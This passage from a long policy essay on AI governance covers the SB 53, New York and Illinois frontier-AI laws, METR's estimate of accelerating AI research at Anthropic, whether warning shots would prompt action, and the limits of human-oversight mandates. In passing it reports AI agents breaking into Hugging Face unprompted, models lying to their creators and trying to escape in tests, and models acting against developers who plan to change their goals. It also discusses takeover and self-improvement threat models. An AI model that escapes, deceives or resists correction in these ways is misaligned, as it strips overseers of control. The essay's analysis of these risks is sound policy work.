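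SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives legal force to company policies such as Anthropic's, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can legally change it, even to raise a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

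The penalties fell too. If a violation of SB 1047 had hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to order the developer to stop. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations.

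SB 53 is also slower to adapt to better training methods. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing thresholds by regulation every year. Under SB 53, a department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides. Even if training efficiency improves only threefold a year, the lower rate discussed earlier, after three years developers could match a 10^26 model with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

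### Who checks compliance

Requiring a company to follow its own safety plan achieves little if nobody can tell whether it does. Akerman, an American law firm, observes that California and New York have no clear way to verify compliance yet. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill required annual audits from 2030, which gave the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

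Illinois will require independent audits from January 1, 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, though it may remove trade secrets and other sensitive material. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether that framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company whose framework promises little could pass easily.

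Most of these rules are new. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wilson Sonsini reports that most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. The European Commission published a template in November 2025 for reporting incidents with advanced general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the underlying duty to report "without undue delay".

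From August 2026, the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, so a European fine could matter to a large developer in a way an American one would not.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. New York's yearly summaries begin in 2028, and Illinois has to produce its first by January 1, 2029. The states will combine the reports and remove the companies' names, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records laws. A summary with no incidents would be reassuring about disasters with casualties but much less so about loss of control, because developers don't have to report a model's escape if no one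 is hurt or deceived.

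## Whether AI capabilities could outrun institutions

Much of the disagreement over AI policy depends on two lengths of time. One is the time between the first clear evidence of a dangerous capability and the point when nobody can undo the harm. The other is how long governments, companies and the public need to notice the evidence, decide how to respond and act.

MIRI argues for an early halt on the assumption that AI capabilities may advance faster than institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for resilience, assume that institutions will have enough time. People who want to protect human roles also need time to act before employers and governments stop depending on workers.

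The speed of AI can mean at least three things: how fast models improve, how much AI accelerates the research that improves them, and how fast everyone else starts using AI.

### How fast models improve

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers almost eight months of progress, so one such result can't show whether progress has recently sped up.

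METR (2026) also reported in February that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, so it needed longer tasks to measure stronger models. Metavert found on October 6 that METR had not updated its public tracker since May 8. The lack of a new record in those months is not evidence of a slowdown.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

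Epoch AI's data from early September 2026 show no second acceleration. The best public score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year in both periods.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence of a further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff worked from August 12 to October 29. On November 5 they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled. The main calculation, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, uses Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. The company's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the true figure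 could be in a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR counted unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only when such models are included, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Wildeford is right, a government that watches public scores will learn of a change in pace months after the companies do.

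Part of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up with its rivals. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best public models gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it slightly ahead. Extending that period by six weeks to include Claude Opus 5 also lowers the 22 points to 18. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. METR said the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

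METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI multiplies this by about 1.6. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the whole company's gain could still be modest. If AI made 40% of the work 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.6 times faster.

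Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 judged that the company's newest model was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on research was "in line with current trends". But after seeing the internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed.

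Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might help others go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment on a question that is very important for policy.

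### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A company could double its pace of AI development once and then hold that pace. The possibility that each improvement makes the next one come sooner matters more to whether a takeover could happen within months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use elasticities to model how AI capability and research productivity raise each other. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in capability makes research 0.6% more productive, and a 1% gain in research productivity raises capability by 0.5%. The product of these elasticities is 0.3, so a 10% gain in capability leads to a further 3%, then 0.9%, and so on, for a total of about 14%. If the elasticities are instead 1.5 and 0.8, their product is 1.2, and the same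 10% gain leads to a further 12%, then 14.4%, with each round larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI could become very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. That is a reason to be cautious about METR's figure, which covers tasks that are easy to specify and check.

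We can't tell which of the two situations a company is in from its speed alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can be fast without being self-amplifying. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. In that case, a speed limit on one developer would cover only part of the process, and McCandlish's worry about handing others a road map would be well founded.

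### How fast society adopts AI

Spending on AI is growing quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of the rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's growing share of that revenue. Anthropic has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

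Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. If a software firm spends ten times as much on AI for its programmers, AI companies' revenue rises as much as if nine similar firms had started using it. But one software firm's extra spending does little to change how hospitals, courts or ministries work.

Unreliability helps explain why capable models spread slowly. METR's usual time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, a failure rate far too high for most employers. A model that succeeds at four out of five tasks would complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time. Firms therefore need people to check the work, and they have to redesign jobs around the checking. Anthropic has access to its models before any customer does, but it still uses them mostly as assistants to human researchers.

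### Why rival views fit the same figures

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted rapid progress in laboratories and slow change elsewhere, and Derek Thompson thinks the economy has so far matched their prediction. But this pattern is weak evidence against a sudden takeover because, according to MIRI, a system could become dangerous inside the company that built it, before any ordinary customer had adopted it.

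Adoption statistics are much more directly relevant to gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence only where institutions install AI. If ministries take 20 years to automate, legislators have about that long to protect human roles. If competition makes ministries automate in five years, most of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose would have to start almost at once.

Evidence about AI research better separates the takeover view from the normal-technology view. Narayanan makes an exception to his framework for something like recursive self-improvement, so a self-sustaining acceleration would count against his view. It would not prove that a takeover follows, which would also require showing that a very capable system can gain power its owners didn't mean to give it. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can sometimes do this on a small scale, but people contained them.

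### What the forecasts are about

Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. He says a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away, near the early end of the project's range of 2 to 10 years from 2025. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

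Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range. One surprise like this is a good reason to put more weight on early dates, but it doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too cautious.

People forecast different events as well as different dates. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean that AI substantially helps to build its successors, which Anthropic's staff already report, or that it designs them with no human involvement, which nobody has demonstrated. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is about the transformation of the economy. Both forecasts would be right if an AI company automated all of its research in 2028 and hospitals were still reorganizing around AI in 2045, but the earlier date is the relevant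 one for someone who fears an AI takeover.

### How long a law takes

Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. American states have moved faster. The table compares three of their intervals with Epoch's trend of 14 points a year and with 27 points a year, roughly the rate if the whole frontier sped up by METR's factor of 1.9.

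| Law | Interval | Length | Rise at 14 points a year | Rise at 27 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | From the veto of SB 1047 until SB 53 applied | 15 months | 18 | 34 |
| New York, RAISE Act | From first signature until it applies | About 12 months | 14 | 27 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From enactment until the first required audits | About 17 months | 20 | 38 |

A 20-point rise is as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If the current trend continues, the models that Illinois's auditors first examine will be about that far ahead of the ones legislators knew when they voted. At the faster pace, the gap would be almost twice as large.

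This comparison understates how quickly institutions can act. Governments can restrict exports by order within days, and the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire auditors within about three months. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused training without waiting for a law. Legislators can also delegate power in advance, as SB 1047 would have done for its computing thresholds. Preparatory governance is valuable largely because it shortens the time between evidence and action. But an agency can't use emergency powers until someone recognizes the emergency, and the clearest evidence of a faster pace has so far come from data that Anthropic chose to share.

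Legislators can also act too early. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the AI Act could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. Amending a poorly designed law would take years, and faster technological change would also make the mistake worse.

### Evidence that would move each side

People who doubt that AI will outrun institutions should worry more if the acceleration appears in every leading company's models, and if it extends to work that is hard to check, such as choosing which research is worth doing. They should worry even more if AI begins to make the most important contributions to new models on its own, which METR found it can't do yet.

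The case for an imminent takeover would weaken if Anthropic's pace fell back towards its old rate as rivals stopped being a source of easy gains, or if a shortage of chips or data held up research despite much better AI assistants. It would also weaken if benchmark scores rose for several years but AI improved little at open-ended work. Slow adoption of AI by firms would not weaken the case, though it would give people who fear gradual disempowerment more time.

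Much of this evidence exists only inside the companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to its policy. The company could also show the redacted material to a government agency bound to secrecy, so officials could test METR's conclusions without giving competitors the road map Anthropic wants to withhold.

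## Whether a warning will come in time and be acted on

If AI causes serious but recoverable accidents before it can cause a catastrophe, and governments respond well, it is enough to prepare now and restrict AI later. If there is no warning, or people misread one, governments have to restrict AI before anyone can prove that the restriction is needed.

Several things have to go right for a warning to help. Suppose there are four: an accident happens early enough, people trace it to AI, they conclude that AI development is the problem, and governments have a workable response. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 41%. Three warnings would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 79%, but only if they fail independently. They probably wouldn't, because a government without AI experts would mishandle the second warning for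 the same reason as the first.

### The case for preparing

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what its abilities, dangers and benefits will be. They also assume that a technology with AI's military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

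Under their plan, companies would publish safety information and report the sensitive parts to a federal agency. Auditors would check whether each company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. The law would protect employees who warn the government of serious dangers, and a reserve of outside experts could advise officials in an emergency. Agencies would decide which models a law covers, because legislators can't update definitions fast enough. For example, California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model and said the final training run for its base version had cost less than $6 million.

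Winter and Bullock call the plan radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the expense. But they would accept very little harm to innovation. Someone who fears extinction may ask why such high stakes justify unlimited spending but not slower progress. They answer that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies slowed down, that AI might prevent other catastrophes, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The historical record is weak evidence about extinction, since it can't include a technology that killed everyone.

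The plan also leaves out new emergency powers. Winter and Bullock accept that a loss of control or an engineered pandemic would require quick executive action, but they fear governments would abuse such powers. They think the US government did this in 2026, when it used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Their caution is reasonable, but it means even a well-informed government might lack the authority to stop a company in time.

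### Plans for responding to incidents

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes more enforcement. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. As written, the proposal covers only publicly released models, though Ortega says companies could also prepare such cases for models used internally.

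An agency that receives incident reports has to decide which ones matter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for this decision on ten incidents. Five incidents qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three were discarded. Strategic misalignment in an autonomous agent qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded. Even a carefully designed system may therefore set aside an event that someone worried about catastrophe would want governments to study.

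Gomez and colleagues criticize rules that wait for confirmed harm, because a developer may discover that a model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief does with them. International health rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues recommend similarly automatic reporting when weights are stolen, when a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, or when a developer loses control of one.

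Some harms never produce a single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest tracking such rates as banks track fraud losses, and acting when a rate changes abnormally. This method would suit gradual disempowerment better than incident reports do. But a rate that rises slowly for 20 years may never look abnormal from one year to the next, so governments would also need to set a fixed limit on the rate.

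China has added AI to its general emergency system. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt if-then commitments.

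### The case for acting before proof

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that warnings may come but doubt that they will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

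People also get used to warnings. In tests, AI models have already lied to their creators and tried to escape, but only some of the time and in artificial situations, so most people paid little attention.

Developers may learn little even from a clear failure. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI developers can't investigate failures this way, and instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

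Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main example of a wasted warning. Researchers still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the two think the possibility alone should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 this research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. They contrast this with the September 11 attacks, after which American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the crisis to do it. They conclude that supporters of a ban on superintelligence should be ready for a crisis too. But the Iraq war also shows that a crisis can lead a government to act against the wrong target.

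Some campaigners for a pause add that people may not recognize an AI disaster when it happens. If a system running intensive-care equipment killed patients in many hospitals, early reports might blame power failures or a bad software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, the public might have lost interest. These campaigners therefore think they have to persuade people of the danger before a disaster happens.

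Proof may also come late because the companies that would face regulation control much of the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could hurt the companies in court. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

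Casper and colleagues argue for adopting process rules now rather than for an immediate halt. Process rules govern how developers do their work, while substantive rules limit what they may do. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban. It is also a reason to adopt process rules, because duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence. Most of the 15 proposals from Casper and colleagues would fit easily into Winter and Bullock's program.

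### The premise on which the two sides part

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all four of Winter and Bullock's stated assumptions, but they would reject an unstated fifth, that the danger will become clear while governments can still stop it. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". If a superintelligence gave no clear sign of danger before it was too late, a government following this advice would wait too long, however good its experts were.

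There is some reason to expect visible failures before a catastrophe. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected them to change its goals might act against them before it was capable enough to succeed. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one might overestimate its abilities and get caught. But correcting these failures could leave systems whose faults are harder to see, so early warnings would not guarantee another one before the most dangerous attempt.

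The two sides can still support some of the same laws. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty soon, so they urge people who want one to back the pair's measures in the meantime. Someone could also prepare for cyberattacks, where warnings are likely, and want to ban superintelligence without waiting for a warning. This combination makes sense only if that person thinks the two dangers differ in how much notice they give.

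### When disasters have led to treaties

Past disasters offer some evidence that governments are more likely to reach international agreements when the harm crosses borders, its cause is clear, and a trusted institution already exists. It also helps if a remedy is available and the main countries have an interest in adopting it.

| Event | Harm across borders | Cause | What was ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
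| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | Clear | An American regulator able to change the rules | Reforms in the United States, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | Strong evidence | A UN forum, and substitutes that industry expected to sell | The Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Clear | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which both Cold War blocs trusted | Two treaties within five months |
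| Fukushima, 2011 | Limited | Clear | The same agency | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Worldwide | Disputed | The World Health Organization | A 2025 treaty without the United States or strong enforcement |

These are a few famous cases, and it is easy to find conditions that seem to explain an outcome once it is known. Still, after COVID-19 it is hard to believe that a large death toll alone will produce a strong agreement. The ozone case only partly shows a warning leading to action, because scientists had suggested the danger in 1974 and diplomats had done much of the preparation before anyone found the hole.

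AI lacks several of these advantages. No international body has the atomic agency's combination of technical staff, experience in drafting treaties, and trust from rival powers. The United States and China both expect to gain from advanced AI, while few people had much to gain from a thinner ozone layer. However, at least one remedy has already been drafted, in proposals such as MIRI's treaty.

### Which AI disasters would lead to restrictions

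Some people who want to halt AI development have examined which AI disasters would lead governments to restrict it. They think such a disaster would have to come early, be traceable to AI, shock people, and turn them against building more AI. They think most of the likely disasters would fail at least one of these conditions.

A pandemic would certainly shock people, but investigators might never learn that AI had helped cause it, because an attacker could spread questions across several accounts or use a model on a private computer. Governments would also want AI's help in developing vaccines. If AI succeeded dramatically in war, rival armies would probably want more of it, and much of the evidence would be secret. If armed robots controlled a crowd, people might blame the police or the manufacturer.

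A cyberattack on essential services seems more promising as a warning. In 2021, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, and the resulting fuel shortages got the White House's attention. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours drew much less attention abroad. The damage to daily life seems to matter more than the attackers' skill. But a government might respond by buying AI for defense, and the public could get used to attacks that worsened gradually.

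Whether better defenses are a good response to a disaster depends on the threat model. People who want a halt would think the warning had been wasted, while Narayanan and Kapoor would consider the defenses a success, because they expect society to manage AI by becoming more resilient.

### The US reaction to Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is an example of a warning that came without a disaster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it to about 50 organizations. Companies with early access warned the Trump administration that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. Officials considered strict controls, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested requiring developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs.

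The president planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed it the same day. According to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. On June 2 he signed a narrower version, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for giving the government up to 30 days of early access to the most capable models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. Agencies would also develop secret tests of hacking ability. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models*, the order didn't require testing or make release depend on government approval. Also on June 2, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to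 Mythos.

Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that officials were reacting to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in openly available models.

The episode counts against the idea that governments will ignore every warning. It even persuaded David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and a critic of AI "doomers", that these cyber risks were "more on the real side". The government also acted much faster than any legislature could, but partly because it had no settled process, so companies couldn't know what standard they had to meet. In April, Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily and too harshly. The ban fits that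 prediction quite well, though a short pause might have been reasonable if officials had explained what they needed to check.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos an easy case, because companies could use the model privately to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. They expect biological threats and open models to be much harder to handle. They also worry that companies learned from the ban to keep quiet. If a developer found that its next model could help make biological weapons, its executives might hesitate to tell an administration that had punished disclosure, and the government would then lose the time it needed to prepare.

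### The official response to the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face was closer to the kind of warning that people who fear an AI takeover have in mind, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break in. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the attack would probably have called for immediate escalation as a loss of developer control. Ortega's rules might not have covered it, because it began in an internal OpenAI test rather than with a publicly released model.

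The industry's reaction, which included the employees' letter and OpenAI's training pauses, was stronger than the government's. The main official steps were September's incident channel with China and the White House Accord, whose commitments were still voluntary in early December. Other incidents and concerns, as well as the attack, contributed to both.

Governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but five months after the Hugging Face attack they had an incident channel with no public definition of an incident. The weaker response is unsurprising, since the attack hurt nobody and didn't change most people's lives. Illinois did adopt binding audit rules in July, but legislators had written the bill before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

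Neither episode had produced a durable federal rule by then. The Mythos ban was brief, and its method was an overreaction, though its aim may not have been. Another president could revoke the executive order that came before the ban, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI when he returned to office. After the Hugging Face episode, the government didn't overreact, but it required little of companies beyond what they had already agreed to do.

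Weak first steps can still become useful later. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to limit nuclear tests, several years before the wider treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created its own inspection body, whose methods became a model for operators worldwide. But they became a worldwide model only after a second accident, at Chernobyl, so people who expect the next AI disaster to be irrecoverable can take little comfort from this example.

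## Whether human-oversight rules prevent gradual loss of control

People could lose influence over their institutions without any accident that a government might respond to, so a safeguard would have to work during ordinary business. Many countries already have one possible safeguard, the human-oversight mandate, a legal duty to let a person supervise, override or make decisions in which an AI system is used. Lawmakers wrote these mandates mainly to protect individuals from wrong or unfair decisions. Whether they also protect people's collective influence depends on what human reviewers can do in practice.

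### What three mandates require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as automated if a token reviewer routinely applies the software's results without influencing them. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the European Commission has proposed that Article 22 no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change.

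The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two competent people must confirm the match, though the law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum.

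None of this applies yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties on July 27, 2026, days before the first of them were due to take effect. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The law firm Cobalt says the duties were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

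From July 1, 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must tell the employee and have a person corroborate the result. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer use the same data as the system, while an earlier version required an independent investigation. This change weakens the review considerably, because a manager who rereads a faulty attendance record will probably reach the same wrong conclusion as the software. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law is also narrower than a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

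Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the office of SB 947's author says the law should prevent abuses at work. Both purposes concern harm to identifiable people. The rules make sense without any concern about gradual disempowerment, so their wording is no reason to think the legislators feared it.

### Why oversight might slow gradual disempowerment

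Human-oversight rules may help prevent gradual loss of control even if they weren't written for that purpose. If every dismissal or benefits decision requires a person, institutions continue to need people, who can refuse to cooperate. Officials who review cases also keep some practice in making decisions, which Sahoo considers necessary for people to remain able to govern. And a claimant who loses an appeal can find out who was responsible. For reasons like these, Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the measures they propose.

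Having a person review an AI system's recommendations helps only if that person notices when the system is wrong and has the time and authority to refuse. Even then, thousands of separate reviews would together have to give people some control over where the institution is heading.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

In the best-known recent experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The experiment compared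 right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done without AI.

Other studies find a much smaller problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases by the strictest count, and AI improved participants' performance overall. The paper doesn't treat automation bias as the main bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an aircraft identification task. One group followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

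The choice of participants may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and could earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that found bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. A trained benefits official may therefore be less prone to automation bias than an online worker playing that role. The mammogram study gives reason for doubt, because its radiologists were also working in their own field.

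A reviewer's willingness to disagree with an AI also doesn't prove that they are catching its errors. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in only 55% of cases, but they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. A regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI would have thought the oversight was working.

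### Time and authority to refuse

People check recommendations less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so required extra work. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

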